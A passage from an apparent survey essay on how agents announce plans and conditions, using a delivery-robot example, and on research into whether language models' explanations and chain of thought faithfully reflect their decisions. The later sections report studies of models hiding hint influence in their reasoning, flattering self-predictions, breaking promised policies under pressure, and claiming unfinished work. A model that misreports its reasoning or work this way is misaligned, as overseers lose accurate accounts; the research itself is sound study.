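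This only works if the decision lasts. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, describes stability as an intention's rational resistance to reconsideration. He connects it with people's limited time and attention and their need to coordinate with others. Habit, rather than deliberation, often determines whether they reopen a question. He also tries to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

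The delivery robot illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of such a habit. Suppose it estimates the chance of a blockage from the last 20 readings of a corridor sensor. At an off-peak hour, it prefers the corridor if six readings show a blockage (an estimate of 0.3) and the lift if seven do (0.35). If the true chance stays at 0.3 and the readings are independent, 20 readings will include seven or more blockages about 39% of the time. A robot that recalculated before every trip would keep changing its plans because of noise.

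If the robot instead reconsidered its choice only when the estimate passed 0.4, noise would have this effect about 11% of the time. But the robot may then sometimes keep to the corridor when the lift has become better. If the true chance were exactly 0.4, keeping to the corridor would add an average of 24 seconds per trip.

*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formalizes an agent's commitment to a goal by specifying when the agent may drop it. For the robot's goal of delivering a parcel, the conditions might be that the parcel has arrived, delivery has become impossible, or the recipient has cancelled. The conditions for changing its route can be much weaker, since the robot can give up the corridor and still pursue the delivery.

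### Deriving a conditional statement

An engineer can add conditions to "I will take the corridor" by working out when the robot's choice would change. If p is the chance of a blockage, the corridor takes 4 + 6p minutes on average. Off-peak, the lift takes 6 minutes, so the corridor is slower on average once p is above one third. In the rush hour the lift takes 10 minutes, and the corridor's average never exceeds that.

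For a robot that always takes the route with the shorter expected time, the full statement is therefore: "I will take the corridor. Off-peak, I would switch to the lift if the chance of a blockage rose above one in three. In the rush hour, I would not switch." Adding that the present estimate is 0.3 helps the recipient see that the off-peak plan is close to changing.

The threshold in the statement also depends on how long the lift takes. If it takes L minutes, the threshold is (L − 4)/6. If a repair cut the lift's off-peak time to 5 minutes, the threshold would fall to one in six, and the robot would switch at its present estimate of 0.3.

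The stated condition has to be the one the robot acts on. If the robot reconsiders only above 0.4, it may change course only past that point, even though the lift becomes better at one in three. An engineer who derived the statement from travel times alone would miss this, because the rule for when to reconsider is in the program that steers the robot.

No statement can list every condition. A fire alarm or a flat battery would also stop the trip, but the recipient can assume that. The agent should state the conditions that are fairly likely to arise and would change what the recipient does.

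### Statements about the future and about past cases

A conditional statement about a future trip needs only hypotheticals. But people often ask about the next trip because the last one went badly, and the answer may then include a counterfactual. The table uses the off-peak trip on which the robot met a blockage and took 10 minutes.

| Statement | What the agent needs | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
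| "I will take the corridor at three." | The decision it has settled on | Report of an intention |
| "I would take the lift if the chance of a blockage were 0.4." | Its decision rule, run with the new figure | Hypothetical about the policy |
| "An off-peak trip by lift would take 6 minutes." | A model of the building, or suitable trials | Hypothetical about the world |
| "I would have taken the lift that day if I had known about the blockage." | That day's inputs and program, with one input changed | Counterfactual about the policy |
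| "The lift would have been quicker that day." | That day's circumstances and a model of the building | Counterfactual about the world |

Suppose the robot now promises to check for blockages before it leaves. It can choose this rule knowing only that checking saves time on average. But it can claim that the rule would have prevented the earlier delay only if it also knows both counterfactuals, that it would have switched to the lift and that the lift would have been quicker.

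### Reading conditions from a plan or a policy

The conditions are easiest to find in a *contingent plan*, which branches according to what the agent observes. If the robot has a camera at the depot, its off-peak plan might be to look down the corridor, take it if it is clear, and otherwise take the lift. The trip would then average 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 minutes. Each branch is a conditional statement, and the recipient can check its condition by looking into the corridor herself. But the plan covers only what the planner anticipated. If it has no branch for a broken lift, the accurate answer to "what if the lift breaks down?" is that the robot would have to plan again.

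A learned policy specifies an action for every situation but has no branches that people can read. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, build a readable summary by watching the agent. They reduce each situation to a few facts, such as what the agent is holding, and count how often the agent takes each action and what happens next. These counts form a *policy graph*, whose points are situations and whose arrows are actions with their probabilities.

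An observer then proposes a desire, defined as taking a certain action in certain situations. The agent's *intention* to fulfil that desire is the probability that it will do so from its present situation, added up over all the paths that lead to fulfilment. The observer also sets a *commitment threshold*, and the program ignores any intention below it. With a low threshold, the program explains more of the agent's behaviour but is wrong more often.

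The researchers tried this on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents cook onion soup and serve it. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes and set the threshold at 0.5. In one situation, an agent was holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup, and its intention to serve was 0.505. The program could answer three questions:

- What do you intend to do? Serve the soup.
- Why use the pot now? Doing so raises the probability of serving by 0.08 on average.
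- How will you serve it? Collect the soup, move right, move down and hand it over. Along this path, the probability rises to 0.82, then 0.89, then 1.

However, the agent gave up serving 49.5% of the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues traced this to its partner, which was standing near the dishes and might have been picking one up. A partner stuck with a dish stopped cooking, so the agent often left the soup for it to serve. The statement "I intend to serve the soup" would therefore be wrong almost as often as right. "I will serve it unless my partner needs to" would be far more useful, but the researchers found that condition by examining the graph themselves. One version of the "how" question could help an analyst find such conditions, because it samples many possible futures, including those where the intention falls below the threshold.

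The graph records associations, so an analyst would still have to move the partner in the game to confirm that the partner's position causes the agent to change its plan. The graph also cannot support conclusions about actions the agent never took while the researchers were watching. A graph of the delivery robot would show only corridor trips, so an outside observer could not use it to find the one-in-three threshold.

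Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the intention value mixes what the agent is trying to do with what it is able to do. Suppose one robot always heads for the recipient, but a faulty door stops it half the time. A second robot could always get through but turns back on half its trips. Both have an intention of 0.5 to deliver. Montese's remedy, still in development, is to also calculate a *potential intention*, the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil its desire to deliver. This is 0.5 for the first robot and 1 for the second, so only the second could be doing more to deliver.

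Neither value measures commitment in Bratman's sense. A robot that has settled on the corridor and one that recalculates every minute may take the same route on every recorded trip. To tell them apart, an engineer could give both a slight reason to change, such as a seventh blockage in 20 readings, and see which one switches.

### Editing what an agent believes and wants

Another way to predict a change of course is to estimate an agent's beliefs and desires, alter one of them and work out where the agent would then go. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as a classroom or somewhere to eat. Each pedestrian has preferences among the places and may wrongly believe that some are closed.

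A neural network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from their earlier walks. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and the path so far, so a researcher can edit an estimate and rerun the prediction. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for another kind of place, the predicted probability of going to that kind of place rose by about 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Editing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians who were not in the training data.

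These results show that the edits move the predictions in the right direction, but not that the pedestrians would behave as predicted. The researchers therefore gave the simulated pedestrians the same altered beliefs or preferences halfway through a walk and let the simulator choose a new destination. The network's top prediction matched that destination in 6 to 22% of cases, depending on the condition, and its top five included it in 33 to 47%. Guessing at random among 24 places would give about 4% for the top prediction and 21% for the top five. Without any edits, the network's top prediction at the halfway point was correct about 36% of the time.

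Doering and colleagues claim only that the predictions are consistent with the pedestrians' behaviour, not that the method fully predicts it. They call the edited cases counterfactual, but the simulator samples the new destination afresh instead of reusing the random draws from the original walk. The network also learned from the simulator's records of what each pedestrian believed and wanted, and no such records exist for real people.

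An agent that stores its own beliefs and goals can avoid the hardest part of this task, which is inferring them from behavior. For example, an engineer can change the delivery robot's stored probability of a blockage and rerun its program. This works only if the robot actually uses the stored probability.

### Using an inclination as evidence

An agent may also learn something from what it is about to do. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two slot machines that detect whether a player is drunk and adjust their payouts. The machine a player is drawn to depends on whether she is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, but players do not know this. The four combinations are equally common.

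| Player | Lights | Machine she is drawn to | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Not blinking | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. To check that the machines meet the legal minimum payout rate of 30%, inspectors assign players to them at random and find that both pay out exactly 30% of the time. Neither result favors one machine over the other. But a player who always goes against her inclination wins 45% of the time, because the casino sets low payouts on whichever machine she is drawn to.

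The player does not need to know about the lights or the effect of drink. She asks how often she would win on each machine when she is drawn to machine 1, and then how often she would win on each when she is drawn to machine 2. In symbols, she chooses the action a with the highest E(Y<sub>X=a</sub> | X = x), where Y is winning and x is the machine she is drawn to. This quantity is counterfactual because it combines the choice she was about to make with the result of a different choice. She can still measure it by stopping just before she plays, noting her inclination and then choosing at random. The computer that recorded the staff's choice of route and sometimes overrode it used the same method.

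In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm averaged about 150 fewer wins than the best possible choices would have produced. An algorithm that also took the player's inclination into account fell about 11 wins short. A third, which started with records of how players fared when they followed their inclinations and favoured the better-looking option early on, fell about 1 win short. Most of the improvement came from taking the inclination into account.

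Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best rule that uses the inclination is never worse than the best rule that ignores it. If no hidden factor affects both the inclination and the outcome, the two rules do equally well. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* adds that the larger set of options gives the agent more to explore.

It is less clear how often this would help a software agent. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) objects that, while people may not know what causes their intentions, a program's interface defines its possible inputs. A learning program with access to those inputs can therefore probably observe the causes of its own choices.

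The objection is weaker when an agent is made up of several programs that do not share their inputs. Suppose the delivery robot's steering network has learned from staff to propose the lift only during rush hour, which it recognises by the noise in the lobby. The program that announces arrival times has neither a microphone nor a clock. For that program, a proposal to take the lift is evidence of rush hour, so it should announce 10 minutes instead of the average of 7. It could also recommend the corridor, which would take 5.8 minutes on average.

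An agent that uses its inclinations in this way must announce its final choice, which may differ from its inclination. For example, a gambler who has learned the casino's trick will play machine 2 when she feels drawn to machine 1.

### When the announcement changes what people do

The robot's figures so far come from unannounced trips, and people may act differently once they know its plans. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman) distinguishes between predicting what people will do and planning to change it. In its example, Harold uses the south door only when his favourite food truck is parked to the south. Seeing him use that door is a good sign that he is heading south, but urging him to use the door would not send him to the truck if he still believed the truck was in the north. To change where he goes, his friend Grace needs a causal model of how his beliefs and desires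 lead him to act.

Ho and colleagues discuss people, but the same distinction applies to a robot's announcements. An announcement is an intervention, so logs of unannounced trips do not show its effect. Staff who hear that the robot is coming might move their trolleys. If this cut the chance of a blockage to 0.1, the corridor would take 4.6 minutes and the robot would have more reason to keep to its plan.

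Suppose instead that when the robot announces the corridor, people come out to hand it more parcels, which raises the chance of a blockage to 0.5. The corridor would then take 7 minutes, and at an off-peak hour the lift would be faster. But if the robot announced the lift, people would stay in their offices, the corridor would take 5.8 minutes, and the corridor would be faster. If the robot always chose the faster route after making its announcement, either announcement would turn out false.

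The robot can solve this problem by committing to the route it announces. After saying it will take the lift, it does so even though the corridor has become slightly faster. The trip takes 6 minutes, which is 12 seconds longer than an unannounced trip by corridor, but people can rely on the announcement. The robot could also truthfully announce that it will take whichever route is faster when it leaves, but this would not help someone who wants to meet it on the way.

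Telling people when an agent would change course can also affect their behaviour. If a member of staff who dislikes robots in the corridor learns that frequent blockages will send the robot to the lift, they have a reason to block the corridor with trolleys. An engineer could test how people respond by announcing the route on randomly chosen days and comparing blockages on those days with blockages on other days.

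### When the robot changes its plan

A statement can also go out of date without anybody responding to it. If the estimated chance of a blockage rises to 0.4 at two o'clock, a robot that always takes the faster route will drop its plan to use the corridor at three, and "I will take the corridor" becomes false. The conditional statement remains true, but it will mislead a recipient who does not know that the condition has been met. If the lift has become faster, the conditional statement is false too, because the threshold has moved.

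The robot can deal with both problems by storing each statement with the figures behind it and a list of its recipients. Whenever it replans, it compares the new plan and conditions with the stored ones. It should tell recipients if the route has changed or if a condition they may be relying on is no longer correct. Small changes in the estimate that affect neither are not worth a message.

A correction should explain what changed. Montese gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to change lanes but brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. In her model answer, the car had intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, believed it could do both, and put safety first when it detected the other vehicle. This separates the original intention from the reason for dropping it, so the passenger does not have to conclude that the car never meant to change lanes.

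But a program could write the same account afterwards for a car that had never planned to change lanes. A log entry made before the other vehicle appeared would be better evidence of the original intention, as long as the program steering the car wrote the entry or acted on it.

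## Checking what language models say about their own plans

In an agent built on a language model, the same neural network writes the agent's plans, its explanations and the commands that other software carries out, such as "take the lift". The explanations can still be unfaithful, because the network learned to explain decisions from text in which people explain theirs. It can therefore produce a good reason for taking the lift whether or not that reason affected its choice.

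Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, or lead up to an answer the model would have given without it, even though it reads like a record of the decision.

Researchers can check what a language model says about its plans against its behaviour. They can change part of the input and see whether the stated reason still fits, have a reader use the explanation to predict what the model will do in other cases, or ask the model what it would do in a situation and then put it in that situation.

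### Changing an input

Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot at an off-peak hour. The model's instructions contain the usual travel times, 5.8 minutes by corridor and 6 by lift, and a note from a dispatcher saying he would take the lift. The model sends the robot by lift and explains that it did so to avoid a blockage. An engineer can test this explanation in three steps.

1. Delete the note and leave the rest of the instructions as they were.
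2. Run the model many times with the note and many times without it, each time in a new conversation, because its answers vary.
3. If the note affects the choice, check whether the explanations mention it.

Suppose the model takes the lift in 90 of 100 runs with the note and in 20 of 100 without it. An explanation that never mentions the note leaves out a major cause. The engineer still can't tell which runs the note changed. As with the robot at the closed door, the two rates show only that between 70 and 80 of the 90 lift trips depended on the note. Ward and colleagues edited prompts in a similar way to test what GPT-4 intended.

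The best-known early demonstration came from Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards it, but their written reasoning did not mention the added text. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used similar hints, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. One set of six hints changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave to multiple-choice questions, and another set changed 16%.

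In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* showed that models built to reason at length before answering also fail to acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives that study's faithfulness figure for one such model, DeepSeek R1, as 39%. In its own tests of reasoning models, the figure was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the explanations and 82.6% when a simpler program judged the same ones. For hints that invite the model to agree with the user, the two judges differed by 43 percentage points. A remark such as "the dispatcher seems to favour the lift" might count as admitting the influence or merely as repeating the note. The studies also used different questions and hints, so the higher figures do not show that newer models explain themselves more faithfully.

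*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that leaves out a hint is not always unfaithful. The dispatcher's note might lead the model to reconsider the risk of a blockage, and the model might then choose the lift because of that risk. In that case the explanation is incomplete, but the reason it gives is real. The engineer can test this by changing the stated reason as well. If she sets the chance of a blockage to zero and the robot still takes the lift, avoiding blockages was not its reason for staying out of the corridor.

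Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also object, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that the test only works on models that fall for hints. As models improve, they fall for fewer hints, so the test has less to measure.

An experimenter can also alter the reasoning instead of the input. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents that move through small grid worlds presented as text. The researchers inserted part of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act. The action followed the inserted reasoning, so the reasoning helped determine the action in this setting. But reasoning can affect an action and still omit the hint that shaped the reasoning.

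### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

The model can also propose the change itself. A doctor might ask a model why it rated a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk, and the model might reply that it would have rated him low risk at 110. The doctor can check this by starting a new conversation and giving the model the same description with the blood pressure changed to 110.

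A good answer should be *valid* (the change alters the decision) and *minimal* (no smaller change would). At an off-peak hour, the delivery robot switches to the lift when the chance of a blocked corridor passes one in three. "I would take the lift if the corridor were always blocked" is valid, but the recipient learns almost nothing from it. "I would take the lift if the chance rose from 0.30 to 0.31" is more precise but false, because 0.31 is still below the threshold.

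*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of bad answer. The researchers asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could run every one and see exactly where a model's decision changed.

When the researchers simply asked for a change that would alter the decision, the models' answers were valid in 97% of income cases on average, but the changes were usually far larger than needed. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer every time, but in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, an average of only 36% of answers on the income task were valid. Across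 all three tasks, the models found a smallest valid change only 15% of the time.

The researchers looked for simpler explanations of this failure. One model's decisions were stable enough that 91% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under 50 rewordings of the task. Some models could also measure the size of a change almost perfectly. But in 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own decision, and reasoned as though another system would make the prediction. Telling it to predict itself raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

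Newer models may do better, although the more capable models in this study had no clear advantage. To find the robot's switching point, an engineer should still run the model at several blockage rates instead of asking it for the answer.

### Letting a reader predict the model

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test.

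1. Ask the model a question and have it explain its answer. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork.
2. Write a related question, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly there.
3. Have a reader infer the model's answer from the explanation. Here the reader would expect "yes".
4. Ask the model. GPT-4 answered "no".

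GPT-4's first explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer. On factual yes-or-no questions, readers' inferences matched GPT-4's answers 81% of the time when it wrote its reasoning before answering, and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for reasoning written first. They also found almost no relation between how plausible people rated the explanations and how well the explanations predicted the model's answers. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more faithful.

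A figure of 81% is hard to interpret because the reader might have guessed many answers without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore have each reader predict twice, once with the explanation and once without it. Their score is (A − B) / (1 − B), where A is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and B is the share without it. A reader who improves from 70% to 80% gains 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, so the score is 33%.

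They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five other language models as readers. Most pairs came from real records that differed in at most two facts, such as a patient's age and chest pain. Every model's explanations helped the readers on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. Randomness in a model's answers limits the score but does not account for most of the shortfall. For example, the score for Qwen3-32B was 36%, but a reader who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 78%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same comparison with both people and language models as readers, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

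Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five readers. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Scores were lowest on such moral dilemmas, averaging 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

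The choice of altered cases also matters. The robot that is barred from the lift might say it takes the corridor because the corridor is faster. A reader who believes this explanation will predict every trip correctly until the lift is faster and the robot still takes the corridor.

### Asking first and testing afterwards

An engineer can test a model's account of what it will do by describing a situation, asking how it would act, and then putting it in that situation in a separate conversation. For example, she asks a delivery robot whether it would take the lift if a nurse requested quiet, records the answer, and later gives the robot a delivery with that request.

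In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this design with very short outputs. They gave a model the start of a sentence and asked what the second letter of its next word would be. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They also asked whether the model would pick an even number and, in a separate question, whether it would pick the option that brought more wealth.

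Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. GPT-4o was then trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and its accuracy on new tasks rose from 33% to 49%. To test whether it had only learned patterns that any model could learn, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

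Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may run part of the computation that would produce its answer and then read off the letter. This would also explain why self-prediction failed for longer outputs, such as the main character of a story the model would write. Self-prediction is similarly hard for an agent that reasons for several pages before it acts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which a model must predict, without reasoning step by step, the verdict it would reach on an ethical dilemma if it did.

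Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied behaviour that matters more to the people who use agents, such as breaking rules, lying under pressure and giving in to pushback. They measured how often 12 model configurations did these things in different conditions and asked the models to predict the rates. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, with a different exam subject for each condition. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

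The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the same description but asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
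| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the exact questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general made its answers more flattering but its predictions no better. When a high rate was harmful, the models' estimates of their own rate were on average 0.15 lower than their estimates for a generic agent. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller models.

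In some tests, the models behaved so similarly that there was little for any of them to know about itself in particular. But in two tests where agents had to keep to a policy, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model. In those two, models shown the test items predicted their own behavior somewhat better when asked about themselves than when asked about agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 against −0.09 and 0.02. Other models' answers about themselves, though, predicted the target model's behavior about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. The models saw only the opening of each task in these two tests, so some of the weakness may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction.

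### Agents that announce a plan and then act

An agent's next step is easier to predict than its general tendencies. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes agents from four model families that stated a plan before bidding in auctions. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid what the item was worth to the agent. When a plan named an amount, the actual bid was almost always close to it, with a correlation between 0.97 and 0.99 and an average difference of less than a dollar. The agents bid badly because they chose bad plans, and the largest errors came from plans that took no account of the item's value.

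A model's promise to follow a rule under pressure is less informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked three models how firmly they would comply with a policy, then pressured them to break it. Every model promised strong or absolute compliance in every run. Gemma then broke the policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. The models usually kept their promises, but an operator could not have used those promises to predict which model or run would fail. The paper suggests that a question about a specific scenario might be more revealing, though nobody tested this. An operator might ask the delivery robot, for example, whether it would still stay out of the ward if a doctor told it to hurry.

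An agent can also sincerely describe a plan that it has no means of carrying out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether an agent will still be running when it is time to keep its promise. Suppose the robot's language model runs only when somebody sends it a message. If it promises to check the corridor at five to three and nobody messages it, it will not check. An engineer can detect this problem from the agent's setup, without testing the model.

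*Empty Commitments* lists other 2026 studies in which agents agreed to follow a procedure and then did not follow it, claimed to have finished work they had not done, or wrote reports that differed from their action logs. An operator should therefore compare an announced plan with the commands that the surrounding software recorded, not with the agent's account of what it did.

Some systems use one model to plan and another to act, so the model that states the plan does not directly control what the system does. According to *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the two models' representations of the current state of the task often differ, and more so when one model is much more capable than the other. If the planner represents a corridor as clear and the actor represents it as blocked, the planner may report its plan accurately and the robot may still do something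 else. Giving the models a more reliable description of the state reduced these differences and raised the success rate.

A model can know something without acting on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that, in grid worlds, the relevant information was often detectable inside the model even when its behaviour did not reflect it. Changes in the model's beliefs also did not consistently account for changes in the action it preferred. An agent that says "I switched to the lift because I learned that the corridor was blocked" could therefore be wrong about its reason, even if it did learn about the blockage and then switch.

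### Learned stories or privileged access

These results allow two interpretations of a model's explanation. The model may be giving the kind of explanation people give for such decisions, learned from human text and fitted to its choice afterwards. Or it may have some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks, which researchers call *privileged access*.

A model can explain its choice correctly by repeating an explanation learned from people, without any access to its own workings. If it picks the faster route, as most people would, the usual human explanation will be correct. To tell whether a model is repeating a learned explanation or reporting on its own workings, researchers need a model whose reasons nobody could guess.

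Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such models. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. They gave each character random weights for the five features, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights.

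Next they estimated the weights behind each model's new choices, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each feature. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both a choice and a report.

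This is good evidence that a model can report some of what drives its choices, but weaker evidence that it looks inward to do so. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training on choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves in a matching way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the wider research similarly. It argues that models predict their own behavior better than other models can because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this does not show they are aware of how they process information.

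The 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues found evidence of a small amount of privileged access in ordinary use. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Readers scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the model's own explanation, even when the other model was stronger. But other models' explanations scored at least 28%, so most of what helped readers was available to an outsider.

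Blandfort and Pawar's negative result is compatible with this because their models had to forecast how often they would misbehave across many situations, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models explained a decision on a specific case. Binder and colleagues had already found a similar limit. After they trained models to predict whether Llama 70B would give in to a user's doubts, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The evidence for privileged access is strongest for short outputs and for the weights behind a particular type of choice, and weakest for the questions an operator most wants answered, such as whether this agent, unlike others, will break a rule under pressure.

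### Training models to explain themselves

Models get little practice at describing themselves, since they are mostly trained to predict other people's text or solve problems. Several groups have therefore trained them to describe themselves. After Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlation between reported and actual weights for the other half rose to about 0.75. It also rose for choices where the researchers had not set any weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.8.

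Hase and Potts train the written reasoning directly, using the reader test as the reward.

1. Run the model on a question with a hint and on the same question without it.
2. Have a second model read the reasoning from the first run and predict the answer from the other.
3. If the prediction is wrong, ask the original model to rewrite its reasoning so that it reveals whether the hint mattered. Keep the new version if the prediction is now right.
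4. Train the model towards reasoning that leads to correct predictions and away from reasoning that does not.

The method does not penalise following the hint, so a trained model may still defer to the Stanford professor, but it should say so. Hase and Potts measured how well the second model could then detect when hints had influenced answers. To calculate the score, they multiplied the share of influenced answers it caught by the share of uninfluenced answers it cleared, then took the square root. If it catches 90% and clears 40%, the score is 60%. Training raised the score by about 35 points.

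The benefit was much smaller on ordinary variations of a question, where the second model's predictions improved by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to hints against an answer, as opposed to hints for one. A model that has learned to report "the dispatcher recommended the lift" may still omit that a warning steered it away from the corridor.

Other studies report broader gains. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for disclosing the factors that affected their decisions. Their faithfulness scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on tasks not used in training. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one-word explanations that another method had identified as likely to be faithful. The gain in faithfulness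 carried over to other styles of explanation and appeared to extend to longer explanations and new tasks.

Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting it, but the training also changed it, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before. The gains did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to reward the reasoning itself in the most capable models, because a model might learn to write reasoning that scores well and hides what it is doing.

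*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that what they say about themselves agrees with what they do. If a model states that it refuses requests to write discriminatory text, the statement counts as consistent only if the model refuses such requests in separate conversations. The model can reach agreement by correcting the statement, as Anscombe's detective corrects his list, or by changing its behaviour, as the shopper changes what is in his basket. Someone investigating a past decision needs the statement to match what the model did, while a recipient who has planned her afternoon around the robot's announcement needs the robot to do what it announced.

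## Testing the explanation with the people who receive it

A nurse who asks why the delivery robot took the corridor may get a faithful answer and still misjudge what the robot will do tomorrow. She may have had a different alternative in mind from the one the answer addressed, or she may not know how to interpret "5.8 minutes against 6". Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation informs them. Experiments can also show whether people need counterfactuals or whether knowing the agent's purpose is enough.

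### How people decide what caused an outcome

Psychologists have studied causal judgments with simple animations. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, describes clips in which ball A hits ball B and B rolls through a gate. One group of participants rated whether A had caused B to go through. Another group rated whether B would have missed the gate if A had not been there. Across 18 clips, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96.

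Both groups might have reacted only to how the collision looked, so the researchers made pairs of clips with identical collisions. In one pair, B missed the gate both times. Without A, B would still have been blocked in one clip but would have gone through the gate in the other. Participants judged that A had prevented B from going through only in the latter. A theory based only on the forces in the collision has to give the same answer for both clips.

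Eye movements suggest that people imagine the alternative without being told to. Among participants who judged causes, about a quarter of rapid eye movements ended near the path that ball B would have taken without A, compared with 8% among participants who only judged where the ball had ended up.

Gerstenberg's *counterfactual simulation model* reproduces these judgments. It removes the possible cause from the scene, simulates the scene many times with small random variations, and counts how often the outcome changes. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model assigns a probability of 75% to A having caused B to go in.

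People also care how an outcome came about. In another clip, A knocks B into a third ball, which goes through the gate. The third ball would have gone in without B, but participants still held B partly responsible. So a robot that truthfully says "The parcel would have been late anyway" may still leave the person waiting unsure what part the robot played.

### Meaning to help and making a difference

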